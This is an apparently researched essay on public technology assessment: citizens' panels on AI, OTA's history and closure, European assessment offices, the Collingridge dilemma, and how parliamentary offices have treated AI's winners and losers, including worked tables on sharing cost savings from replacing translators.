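| Non-profit commission, 2025 | OpenAI | Hundreds of non-profit and community representatives | How OpenAI's non-profit arm should use its resources |

Meta and Stanford used a deliberative poll, which answers some of the objections to a consensus conference. The organisers survey a large sample, give participants balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Participants don't have to agree, and the organisers report the percentages before and after. Participants in 2023 broadly accepted that a chatbot could draw on a user's past conversations, provided the user knew about it. But Meta chose the subject, and it alone decided what to do with the answers.

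Anthropic let members of the public propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The resulting list overlapped with the company's own by about half. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's list, and later added a principle from the exercise about respect for disability rights to the list it used for its Claude 3 models. The effect was small, but it can be traced to the public's input, which isn't possible for most panels.

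The Belgian panel was the closest in form to a consensus conference. Its 60 members met over three weekends between February and April 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. The panel had a government sponsor and a subject broad enough to include jobs, fairness and power. But negotiators had already agreed on the text of the EU's main AI law in December 2023, so the panel's advice could only affect how the law was applied or what came after it.

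Taiwan's assembly considered a narrower question at a better time. It met in March 2024, when fraudulent advertisements, some with AI-generated celebrities, were a political issue. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required large platforms to verify who had paid for their advertisements. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister when the assembly met, has credited it with shaping the measures. As in Denmark, the claim comes from someone who ran the exercise. But the topic met the Danish office's criteria, since it was moderately broad and lawmakers were soon due to consider it.

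Hardly any of these exercises asked who should benefit from AI. The Global Dialogues surveys ask people whether they expect AI to improve things such as the cost of living and the supply of good jobs. The answers usefully show who feels hopeful, but those hopes may be mistaken. The Collective Intelligence Project does not sell AI models, although it has worked with companies that do.

OpenAI's commission came closest, because it considered how a non-profit that stood to gain from the company's success should help other people. OpenAI set up the commission while it was trying to change its corporate structure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review that change, so OpenAI had a strong interest in appearing generous. Many of the people consulted also had an interest, because they ran the kind of organisation that might receive a grant. After the commission reported, OpenAI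 announced a $50 million fund for non-profit and community groups. The commission could discuss how to spend the non-profit's share of the gains from AI, but others decided the size of that share.

The companies' other exercises asked how chatbots should behave, and Meta or Anthropic could accept almost any answer. The Boston panel demanded in 1997 that technology companies hand over part of their earnings, which would cost an AI developer far more. A developer is unlikely to ask a panel about sharing its earnings and promise to act on the answer, so a parliament or an independent body would have to ask.

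Such a panel, with 15 or even 60 members, cannot estimate how many translators will lose work or how much a law firm's clients will save. Analysts could give it a table of expected gains and losses like the one for the insurer's staff. Members could cross-examine the analysts about the baseline and their choice of groups, then set the weights themselves. The report could list members' answers by occupation and income, so that lawmakers would know whether the people expected to lose had agreed.

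## Whether an assessment can arrive in time

A citizens' panel can question analysts about a table of gains and losses only if the analysts finish it before parliament decides. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained that a government can still change a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about the harm it will do to justify interfering. By the time the harm is obvious, people and companies depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

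Genetically modified crops in the United States show both halves of the dilemma. In 1986 the federal government decided to regulate them under existing laws, and no agency had to ask whether they were desirable for society. *Technology Assessment 2.0* (Lin, 2011) reports that modified varieties later made up 80% of the country's corn and 92% of its soybeans, although only about a quarter of Americans favoured having them in food. Changing course at that point would have meant replacing most of the seed that corn and soybean farmers planted.

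### Winners who can defend themselves

*Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that, to control a harm, a government needs technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as well as knowledge of the harm. Political support depends partly on who has gained from the technology so far, which makes the dilemma worse for questions of distribution.

In the supermarket example, the firm that makes the self-checkout machines is small in the first year, and the cashiers still have jobs, colleagues and perhaps a union. Ten years later, the firm can afford lobbyists and economists, shoppers are used to the short queues, and the former cashiers have scattered into other work. Analysts could now measure what the cashiers lost, but the cashiers are no longer a group that can demand anything.

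Collingridge described how the owners of an established technology protect it from criticism. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought experts tended to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work, while those organisations' opponents could afford less expertise. One of his examples was Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A company that profits early from a technology can therefore spend some of the profit on influencing a later assessment's findings. It can also resist the changes an assessment suggests. The largest American farms, for example, kept the subsidies that OTA had suggested ending.

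Early assessment also has a distributional problem. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, asked how anyone could identify a technology's stakeholders before it was clear what the stakes were and who held them. They observed that the public usually mobilises only after a product reaches the market, sometimes long after.

Uncertainty about who will win can also help, because people who don't know whether they will gain or lose have a reason to agree to fair rules. This is an argument for writing rules on sharing the gains from AI before anyone can forecast them. The argument is weaker than it would have been ten years ago, because investors in AI developers already expect to gain and many translators already expect to lose.

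### OTA's record

OTA usually needed one to two years for a full assessment, partly because its work was thorough. The Congressional Research Service reports that participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University said publication could take 18 months or more, because the studies were so comprehensive and the outside review so rigorous. The farm study took more than two years from the Board's approval to the full report.

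Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, complained in 2001 that reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) too often "came well after the decisions had been made". Five OTA staff members had heard similar complaints when they reviewed 18 reports and interviewed congressional aides of both parties for the office's *Policy analysis at OTA* (1993). The aides generally thought OTA did well on objectivity but less well on readability and timeliness, and some mentioned the long wait for a full report when legislation was looming. The reviewers found that some reports took hours to absorb and others days, and most of the aides said they usually had time only for the summary.

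Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman who campaigned to revive OTA, said in 2006 that its reports were "so timely and relevant that many are still useful today". This is good evidence of their quality, but it doesn't rebut Walker's criticism, since a report can be useful for 20 years and still arrive too late for the vote it was meant to inform.

A better defence is that the reports were only part of the work. OTA's staff also testified, briefed members, ran workshops and wrote background papers. They sometimes published early findings too, as with the interim farm report, which came out in time for the 1985 farm law. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, gives another example in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. After OTA published its first assessment for the debate on the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, both sides of the committees used its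 staff as a shared resource, asking, for instance, whether a particular provision would affect a given state. The staff could answer such questions about distribution quickly because they had already done the assessment.

Blair has reason to defend OTA, but he still counts timeliness among its weaknesses. It is hard to judge how serious the weakness was, because the critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service don't say how many reports were late. They do show that the office had to guess, a year or two ahead, what Congress would be voting on.

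### Assessing a technology while people design it

One way to avoid assessing a technology too late is to involve the people it will affect while engineers are still designing it. *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) describes this approach, which took shape mainly in the Netherlands and Denmark. The approach aims to widen the circle of people who influence a design, rather than to predict the design's effects. Schot and Rip identify three general strategies. In technology forcing, a government sets a standard that existing products cannot meet. In strategic niche management, users try out a new product in a protected setting before it has to compete. The third strategy is to create "loci for alignment", places where developers and other interested parties can work out their differences.

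In the 1990s, a Dutch programme on sustainable technology tried the approach on protein foods that might replace meat. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, reports that companies, universities, supermarkets, ministries, and consumer and environmental groups met three times. The meetings showed that developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and several companies and universities started new research as a result. But Schot's list of participants does not include livestock farmers, who had the most to lose if the foods succeeded. Users and citizens mostly took no part in the rest of the programme, partly because its managers needed concrete options that would attract business funding.

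Another Dutch case was the open consultation on extending the port of Rotterdam, which Schot regards as constructive assessment although it was not called that. It produced ideas for ferries and underground pipelines, and led the government to study some of the consequences in more detail. Yet 71% of the participants surveyed said that citizens had little influence on the outcome. Heiskanen (2005) ran an experiment in Finland on greener forms of online grocery shopping, and reports in *Taming the Golem* that it had no visible practical effect on the technology. The Dutch office that had promoted constructive assessment, now the Rathenau Instituut, turned its attention back to parliament and public debate after an evaluation in 1992.

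Constructive assessment comes earlier but covers less. The participants discuss one design, and lawmakers do not get estimates for groups that did not take part. Many of the decisions that determine who benefits are also not design decisions. Anthropic's and Meta's exercises showed that people who use a chatbot can help choose how it behaves, but those choices will not change how much tax its owner pays.

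Guston and Sarewitz proposed a more continuous approach, which they called real-time technology assessment. Social scientists would work beside laboratory researchers and simultaneously study similar technologies from the past, map who was researching what, track public knowledge and attitudes, and develop scenarios of possible effects with researchers and lay people.

Their example was nanotechnology, on which the US government was then spending more than $400 million a year. Chemists had suggested releasing tiny crystals that would trap air pollution. If people were afraid of breathing the crystals in, surveys might reveal it while the chemists could still change them. The social scientists would then record whether the researchers did anything differently, to test whether the assessment had influenced them.

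Guston and Sarewitz considered nanotechnology already too large and varied for a single assessment, so they recommended pilot projects. They thought organisers might have to pay lay people to take part in such abstract discussions, and they knew of no American research programme that included an assessment of this kind. Such an assessment would also give lawmakers a detailed view of a few laboratories instead of an estimate for the country. For AI, it would depend on companies letting outsiders sit beside their researchers.

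### Shorter documents

Offices can also write shorter reports. GAO publishes Spotlights, which it describes as short, quick-turnaround explainers. A September 2025 Spotlight covers AI agents in two pages, according to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025). POST's briefings and TAB's shorter studies are other examples. Short studies are not always fast, though, since TAB's latest round runs until the end of 2027.

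A two-page document can explain a technology and list the questions it raises, but it doesn't have room to set a baseline, divide the population into groups and estimate who will adopt the technology. Its readers learn that some workers may lose, but not which ones or how much. Short documents also rely mostly on published evidence. Blair makes this point about the Congressional Research Service, whose quick answers serve Congress well on familiar subjects. When little has been published, somebody has to bring experts together and produce the evidence, which takes longer.

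Critics faulted OTA in its early years for producing too many short analyses, and later for concentrating on long-range studies and neglecting what committees needed. Blair now favors doing both, with short documents on request and a full assessment when a technology is changing a whole field.

### Two years of AI

Even the short documents may be out of date within months when they cover AI. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, and followed it with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. This beat the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A few days later Epoch AI found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra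 had roughly tied the new record.

According to a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gap between 169 and 174 is about four months of progress. A point on the index has no fixed value in jobs or money, so the rate shows how fast a description of AI goes out of date but doesn't measure how fast the economy changes.

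Suppose that in December 2024 a committee commissioned a two-year study of who benefits from AI. Analysts would spend early 2025 choosing a panel, survey workers and companies in the middle of that year, and send a draft to reviewers in June 2026. The office would publish the study in December 2026.

| Part of the study | Date of the evidence | Age at publication | Rise in the index since then, on trend |
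|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's questions | December 2024 | 24 months | about 28 points |
| Surveys of workers and companies | June 2025 | 18 months | about 21 points |
| Description of the best models | June 2026 | 6 months | about 7 points |

The latest model the draft could mention was Fable 5, which other models overtook in the autumn. Its section on jobs would also have been out of date. In October 2026 Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Analysts surveying call centres in mid-2025 would have seen only part of that fall. They might well have missed that, in the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

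The forecasts changed even more abruptly. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. Before the update, the member who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A two-year study commissioned now would appear in December 2028, after both dates.

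OTA's milk forecast is a reason to be careful with such dates. But the forecast failed largely because adoption was slow, and AI's effects on wages will also depend on how quickly employers adopt it. A study could therefore be badly wrong about what the newest model can do but much less wrong about what has happened to workers.

### What ages slowly

Some of the information in a distributional study goes out of date much faster than the rest. The best model, its price and its score on a test can change within a few months. Tax rules usually last for years. Congress set the federal corporate tax rate at 21% in 2017 and kept it there in its 2025 tax law. Bargaining power also tends to change slowly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 6.6% of private-sector workers belonged to a union in 2014 and 5.9% in 2024.

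Suppose a company pays translators $100,000 a year and replaces them with an AI service that costs $40,000. The company passes half of the $60,000 saving to its customers through lower prices and pays 21% tax on the rest. Two years later the service costs $4,000.

| Who | AI service costs $40,000 | AI service costs $4,000 | Share of the saving in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | +$30,000 | +$48,000 | 50% |
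| Company's owners | +$23,700 | +$37,920 | 39.5% |
| Government, from tax on profits | +$6,300 | +$10,080 | 10.5% |
| AI developer, in revenue | +$40,000 | +$4,000 | not part of the saving |
| Translators, before they find other work | −$100,000 | −$100,000 | not part of the saving |

A study based on the old price would understate the gains of customers and owners by more than a third and overstate the developer's revenue tenfold. But it would still give the right figures for each group's share of the saving and for the translators' lost wages. If it listed the shares separately from the price, an aide could update the dollar figures in a few minutes. So analysts should spend the two years on the shares, which take a long time to establish, and issue a short note whenever the price changes.

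The shares hold only as long as the conditions behind them do. If new competitors forced the company to pass on 80% of the saving, the owners would get less than half as much. Ownership can also change quickly, as when OpenAI completed its corporate restructuring in October 2025, ten months after the imagined study began. A large enough rise in capability would weaken the bargaining power of people who still have jobs, so the fast-changing part of the study would start to alter the slow-changing part. Analysts can prepare by naming in advance the events that would make them redo the work, such as a fall in wages among translators who kept their jobs.

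The groups may not last either. If AI comes to beat experts at nearly every task, a table that separates translators from accountants will be much less useful, because both will be in the same position. It would make more sense to group people by their source of income, such as wages, investments or a public pension. Those categories should stay useful for longer than occupations, although they would hide differences that matter today.

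As a remedy, Collingridge advised governments to keep several options open and prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, neither of which depends on forecasts. According to Genus and Stirling, he associated inflexible technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. An AI model can be replaced in months, but the data centres that run it have all four features. Collingridge did not explain how to identify the people affected or give them influence, so his advice does not settle who should gain. Still, analysts can assess how hard a decision will be to reverse without predicting what AI will do. If a government offers a new data centre a 20-year tax exemption, they can tell parliament within weeks what withdrawing it in year five would cost and who would fight to keep it.

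## Why assessment offices are closed and what makes them last

Making enemies only partly explains why assessment offices close. Data centre owners who want to keep a tax exemption have a reason to want an office closed if it tells parliament what the exemption costs. OTA made enemies by reporting unwelcome findings, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995, but those enemies had disliked it for years without managing to close it. Two European offices that gave much less offence have also lost their funding.

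OTA was a small agency with many critics. It produced about 750 publications in just over two decades, counting full assessments, background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings. Its appropriation peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service. The $35 million figure that appears in Duffany and elsewhere is the 1992 budget in 2019 dollars. Congress capped OTA at 143 employees from fiscal 1985. Counts of 190 or more from the 1990s probably include contractors.

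### The quarrel over missile defence

OTA's most damaging quarrel was over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in 1983. OTA hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and future defence secretary, to work out whether lasers and similar weapons in space could shoot down missiles heading for the United States. In April 1984 Carter reported that the chance of the shield working as advertised was "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it. The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly.

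The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a critique of OTA the same year. The foundation praised OTA's independence and considered its quality controls about as careful as those of Congress's other agencies. But it accused at least one OTA division of putting "the political goal of discrediting SDI" ahead of balanced analysis, and it accused Carter of disclosing highly sensitive information. It also cited experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who doubted the paper's technical accuracy. OTA's director, John Gibbons, had asked three analysts to review the paper. They commended it and advised him not to withdraw it, but the foundation described all three as unsympathetic to missile defence. Senators without training in physics therefore had to choose between experts who worked on such weapons and reviewers accused of disliking them.

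OTA then studied the subject in its usual way. The New Atlantis describes the 1985 assessment as more balanced and more equivocal than Carter's paper, though it still offered the shield's supporters little hope. In a 1988 study whose classified version ran to about 900 pages, OTA's analysts concluded that the shield would at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used the finding to argue for a smaller programme. That year the Republican senator Jesse Helms said OTA was "obsessed" with proving the plan wrongheaded and dangerous, and called most of its reports useless or irrelevant.

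Rush Holt, the physicist and congressman, defended OTA in 2016 by saying that it could see the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so". The United States never built the shield Reagan described, which supports OTA's judgment. The Heritage Foundation's complaint about procedure was fairer. Carter worked without an advisory panel. He also wrote that the idea should not guide national policy, which went beyond estimating a probability and told Congress what to do. OTA otherwise avoided giving such advice.

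The grievance persisted for decades after OTA closed. According to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020), Bill Posey, a Republican congressman, brought up the Heritage Foundation's charge of leaked information at a House science committee hearing in December 2019. Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist, said that reading OTA's work on the shield could have saved taxpayers $25 billion.

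### Why Congress closed OTA in 1995

The Republicans who won both houses of Congress in November 1994 had promised to cut spending, including Congress's own. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on that budget, told the House that OTA duplicated the work of GAO and the Congressional Research Service, though he also called its service "invaluable" and said it had done a good job. Jim Sasser, a Democrat, had relayed the same complaint about duplication in the Senate in 1979. Later events count against it, because Congress would not have needed to tell GAO in 2001 to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment if other agencies had already been doing OTA's work. GAO then produced 16 assessments by 2019, whereas OTA at its peak published 20 to 30 reports a year.

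Cost does not convincingly explain OTA's closure either. OTA took about 1% of Congress's own budget, and members could have saved money without losing its work. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million, eliminating 50 of its 190 jobs and moving the remaining staff to the Congressional Research Service. Senate appropriators opposed a transfer because they thought the two agencies worked so differently that a merger would harm the Research Service.

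Closing OTA altogether had more symbolic value than shrinking it. Peter Blair, OTA's former assistant director, told Statecraft that closing it let members of Congress claim to have abolished an entire agency. GAO lost 39% of its staff between 1992 and 1998, far more people than OTA ever employed, but it stayed open. Reporters were not much impressed by OTA's closure. According to the political scientist Bruce Bimber, they tended to treat it either as short-sighted or as the end of a congressional perk, like free ice deliveries.

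Critics also called OTA too slow, and it often was, but the National Academies, which took on more studies for Congress after 1995, were frequently slower. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, thought members should simply talk to scientists themselves. Blair answered that Congress needed something like a house inspector, an independent person who checks what everyone else says about the building. A member who calls one scientist may hear only one side of a dispute and never learn what the scientist stands to gain from it.

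Perceived partisanship probably mattered more than Republicans admitted in public. Gingrich called OTA "a staff-driven bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats". Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so House Republicans had always been in the minority when committees requested studies. But partisanship alone cannot explain the timing of OTA's closure. Republicans held the Senate for more than two years after Carter's paper, and OTA's budget kept growing. In 1993 a handful of conservatives tried to end its funding and failed.

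Blair estimates that a third of the members of Congress were new by 1995, and The New Atlantis reports that the large freshman class barely knew OTA existed. OTA had worked mainly for committee chairs, and ordinary members got little from it directly. When the Democrats lost their majorities, they lost every committee chair, so the members who had used OTA most lost their power at once. Some Republicans who knew OTA well defended it. Charles Grassley, who had sat on its Board since 1987, warned that without an unbiased source Congress would rely on organisations with a stake in the programmes they described.

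OTA's lack of political allies is the most convincing explanation, because it accounts for why OTA was closed when it was and why it was chosen over larger agencies. The missile defence quarrel helps explain why so few Republican leaders minded. Blair holds roughly this view, though as a former OTA manager he has reason to prefer it to the explanation that the office was biased. Gibbons was more pessimistic, saying in 2005 that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies kept proving inconvenient to "vested political interests". Blair is not sure that this was the issue in 1995, but thinks it could well be today.

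### Two closures in Europe

Denmark's experience suggests that a good reputation does little to protect an assessment office from closure. The Danish Board of Technology was known abroad for its consensus conferences, and an act of parliament had given it a permanent basis in 1995. In late 2011 a newly elected centre-left government left it out of the next year's budget. Its staff continued to do technology assessment as a non-profit foundation that depends on project funding, much of it from European research programmes. The organisations that pay for each project now have a large say in which questions it studies.

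The Flemish parliament in Belgium closed its Institute Society and Technology at the end of 2012, little more than a decade after creating it. Members of parliament had held half the seats on the institute's board and outside experts the other half, so the institute had formal ties to the parliament it served.

Neither office had been through a quarrel like OTA's over missile defence. Both closed in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments were looking for savings that few voters would notice. The Danish office was closed even though it had a better claim than most to have influenced legislation.

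### Offices that lasted

Comparing the offices that closed with some that survived shows how little a legal foundation is worth by itself.

| Office | Formal basis | Place in the state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Act of Congress, still in force | Separate agency with its own budget | Lost its funds in 1995 |
| Danish Board of Technology | Act of parliament | Separate body with a state grant | Lost its funds after 2011 |
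| Flemish institute | Decree of the Flemish parliament | Separate body attached to parliament | Closed at the end of 2012 |
| TAB | Bundestag's rules of procedure | Contract with a research institute | Working since 1990 |
| POST | Decision of both houses | Unit within the parliamentary administration | Working since 1989 |
| Rathenau Instituut | Government decree | Administratively part of the national academy | Working since 1986 |

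The three offices that lost their funding had stronger legal foundations than the three that survived, but an act that creates an office does not oblige anyone to fund it. Each surviving office belongs to a larger organisation that employs the analysts and runs the building, so nobody could claim credit for abolishing a whole agency by closing the office. Six offices in six political systems are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits Blair's account of 1995.

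Cross-party control did not save OTA, whose Board was evenly split between the parties. TAB probably involves the parties more closely, because members choose its topics by consensus and meet its analysts every month. Each party therefore has someone who knows what TAB does and has helped decide what it studies. German governments are usually coalitions, so a party in opposition also expects to need the office again when it returns to power.

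The 2025 federal election tested this arrangement because it brought in a new chancellor and changed the membership of the committee that oversees TAB. Because of the changeover, TAB's activity report (TAB 2026) covers two years, in which the office completed eight full assessments and six short studies. OTA closed less than a year after the majority in Congress changed.

TAB has also reported findings that politicians did not want. In a short study of nuclear fusion, its analysts concluded that no significant contribution to Germany's energy transition or climate targets was in sight. The coalition that took office in 2025 nevertheless set a goal of having the world's first fusion reactor in Germany. Both positions can be right, because a reactor could arrive after the climate deadlines have passed. Still, the example suggests that an office may be left alone partly because the government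 can go ahead despite its findings.

A contract has its own risks, because the Bundestag could decline to renew it without voting on whether technology assessment is worth having. The institute in Karlsruhe knows that its client will make that decision. Low visibility may also protect an office, but it isn't necessary for survival. POST's short briefings seldom make headlines, while the Rathenau Instituut has a mission to stir up public debate and has lasted even longer.

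### The threat to GAO

Technology assessors that depend on a larger organisation can be vulnerable to cuts in its budget. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49%. Gene Dodaro, who then led GAO, wrote to a member of the committee in June that the cut would reduce staff by 63%. He would then stop the studies that committees had requested, move staff to legally required work, and curtail investment in science and technology.

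Technology assessments were therefore vulnerable, although they had not caused GAO's dispute with the White House. Congress has never given GAO statutory authority to make them and has asked for them only in the reports that accompany spending bills. The dispute was over a finding by GAO's lawyers, which they have since repeated, that the administration was unlawfully withholding funds Congress had approved. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the president's plan to cancel money for health, education and other programmes violated budget law.

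The 49% cut did not happen. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) gives figures that imply a budget of a little over $810 million for fiscal 2026, about the same as the year before. But in May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 25% cut for the following year. The committee rejected extra money for GAO by 33 votes to 27, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). It also kept a clause that would stop GAO from suing over withheld funds unless Congress authorised the lawsuit. In November, Senate Republicans published a draft that omits the clause and would raise GAO's budget by nearly 6% to $860 million. The two houses had until 11 December to agree on a budget or pass another stopgap.

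GAO has also had only an acting chief since Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025. A 1980 law requires a commission of congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates to the president. Krawzak (2026) reports in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* that Republican leaders skipped the commission in November 2026. Committee staff asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon and gave them until eight the next morning. Rand Paul, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months, and that the parties had sent the president separate lists the last time. The parties did send separate lists then, but only after the commission had interviewed some 20 candidates.

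President Trump chose Eric Ueland to lead GAO. Ueland is a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget, which disputes GAO's authority over the administration. Heckman (2026), in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation vote*, reports that the committee approved Ueland, but that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, kept the nomination out of a group vote on the Senate floor. Tillis, who had co-sponsored bills to revive OTA, objected that his party had abandoned the bipartisan process, according to Anderson (2026) in the newsletter *GAO Watchdog*. A long fixed term and a cross-party shortlist are stronger safeguards than OTA's directors had, but in early December 2026 the shortlist depended on one retiring senator.

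### Whether the reports changed decisions

An office under threat usually points to its influence, and OTA had some good examples. In 1994 it examined a Social Security Administration plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. It found the upgrade sound but thought officials had not worked out how the computers would improve service. According to The New Atlantis, Congress used OTA's options and saved several hundred million dollars. OTA never received more than $21.3 million in a year, so that saving would have paid for at least a decade of its work. GAO had already noted problems with the plan, though, so OTA should not get all the credit.

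Lie detectors are a clearer case. In 1983 a congressional committee asked OTA to review the evidence on polygraph tests, and the analysts found no scientific basis for using them to screen employees. In 1988 Congress strictly limited their use by employers, based in large part on OTA's findings. The law protected workers, and polygraph examiners lost business. The New Atlantis also links OTA reports on displaced workers, trucking and preventive health care to particular laws. The link is plausible for displaced workers, since OTA's 1986 study offered Congress ways to respond faster to layoffs, and in 1988 Congress required large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs.

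Other effects are much harder to trace. Former staff say OTA sometimes persuaded Congress to drop a bill, which leaves no law as evidence. Most congressional aides surveyed said the reports were useful, but nobody knows how many people read them. OTA also wrote one-page summaries for members. Bimber thought OTA rarely swung votes visibly and mostly helped committees frame issues.

The European evidence is thinner. The interviews with Danish members of parliament are among the better sources, but members who liked a report may not remember whether it changed their vote. TAB points to rising website traffic, wide media coverage and its regular meetings with members of the Bundestag. These show that its work reaches people, but not that it changed any decision.

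Comparing laws on subjects that an office had studied with laws on subjects it had not would not help much either. Committees tend to request studies on subjects they already intend to act on, so those subjects would produce more legislation even if nobody read the reports. The most reliable evidence would come from following one study closely, as Blair did informally with the Clean Air Act, and recording which provisions members changed after talking to the analysts. An office could keep such a record at little expense, but it would have to decide whether to publish it, because people who lost out from the changes could use the record to blame the office.

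### What caution costs

Offices that can easily offend people but can't easily prove their worth have good reason to write carefully. A cautious analyst studying the insurer whose AI system reads claims could report that "some clerical staff may need to adjust". Nobody at the company would object, but legislators couldn't use that finding to decide on retraining or compensation, because they would need to know how many clerks lose, and how much. If analysts remove every finding that somebody might resent, the office will probably keep its budget but no longer help legislators make decisions.

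OTA's experience suggests that naming winners and losers is less dangerous for an assessment office than it sounds. The farm study, which suggested ending direct payments to the largest farms, does not seem to have made OTA any lasting enemies among members of Congress from farm states. Large farmers had little need to attack the office, because Congress kept paying them. The missile defence studies hurt OTA more because Democrats could use them against a president's favourite programme. The polygraph study changed policy, but the examiners who lost business were a small trade with no political party behind them.

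On this evidence, an office is most likely to be closed when its findings help one party and damage the other party's leaders. An assessment of frontier AI could easily meet both conditions. Governments have built their economic plans around the technology, and the developers can pay for lobbyists and rival studies. An estimate that the gains go mainly to shareholders would help whichever party wanted to tax those gains.

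An office cannot avoid that risk without giving up the question, but it can give its opponents less to attack. All the parties could agree on the groups and the baseline before anyone knows the results, which would make it harder to complain later that the analysts had chosen them to suit one side. Ordinary members, not only committee chairs, should be able to get an answer about their own district, so that more of them would miss the office if it closed. The analysts should give their full estimate but no advice. If Carter had stopped at the probability that the shield would work, the Heritage Foundation would no doubt still have objected, but it would have had to argue about the technology.

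## What assessment offices have said about AI's winners and losers

In their AI reports since 2023, parliamentary offices and GAO have often named groups that might lose. They have rarely estimated how much those groups would lose, and they have written even less about who would gain.

Assessment offices do study AI. Fischer, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung*, searched EPTA's database on behalf of the Austrian parliament and found 67 publications from November 2025 to April 2026, not counting Austria's own or the network's joint reports. They listed seven subjects under AI: the labour market, collective bargaining, robotics, fraud and improper payments, superintelligence, data centres in space, and the limits of generative AI. Two are about workers. None is obviously about profits or market power, although an analyst who studies collective bargaining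 almost has to ask how employers and staff divide gains.

### The joint reports of 2023 and 2024

EPTA's members published their joint report on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the summary, EPTA observed that most of the applications belonged to a handful of companies that could afford to develop them. Because of this concentration, it recommended monitoring the "legitimate business" to protect citizens from bias and misuse, but it did not examine who profited.

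The editors also put six questions to members of the EPTA parliaments, including one about jobs. The members who answered were worried about generative AI's effect on democracy but had more balanced views about work. They expected it to replace tasks more than whole jobs, and to create new jobs for people with the right skills. They also wanted nobody to fall behind for lack of technological literacy. On this view the losers are people who need training, but training would do little for a translator who already uses the new systems expertly and loses commissions because one translator can now do the work of five.

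Some of the national chapters took a wider view. The Rathenau Instituut expected both good and bad outcomes for workers. STOA, the European Parliament's technology assessment body, called for rules to ensure an equitable distribution of benefits, which is a goal rather than an estimate. The Catalan advisory board described the reasoning of large language models as "very shallow", a description that was out of date within about two years. EPTA's remark about the handful of companies has held up much better, which is another reason for assessments to examine ownership.

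A year later the Norwegian office organised EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), to which 19 members contributed. Each wrote about AI in political campaigns, AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of AI. EPTA presented the report to representatives of 27 parliaments in Oslo that October. All three topics concern political power, which a new technology can redistribute. The comparison below omits the report because none of them concerns income.

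### Which workers lose

In Britain, *Technologies and artificial intelligence in the workforce* (Burton and Gajjar, 2024), a short scan for POST, identified two groups likely to lose out from AI. Women do most clerical work, which automation could make redundant. Northern England and the Midlands could gain fewer jobs from AI than London and the South East, according to a 2021 report for the government. For the gains, POST relied on an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. It compared this with Britain's total output of about $3.1 trillion, but did not break the estimate down to show who would receive the gains.

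POST's 2024 scan also suggested questions for Parliament, including how anyone could reliably assess AI's effects on different regions and groups. The question fairly acknowledged how hard reliable evidence is to find, and the scan itself contains an example. It reported a survey of 1,896 economists, which it attributed to the European Parliament's research service, in which 48% expected robots and AI to displace jobs and 52% did not. The same figures come from a canvass that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published in 2014. Pew had asked a mixed group of technology experts what would happen by 2025. Members of Parliament therefore received a ten-year-old guess about the following year as if it were a current division among economists. Anyone who summarises published sources can make this mistake, because each summary drops a little of the detail.

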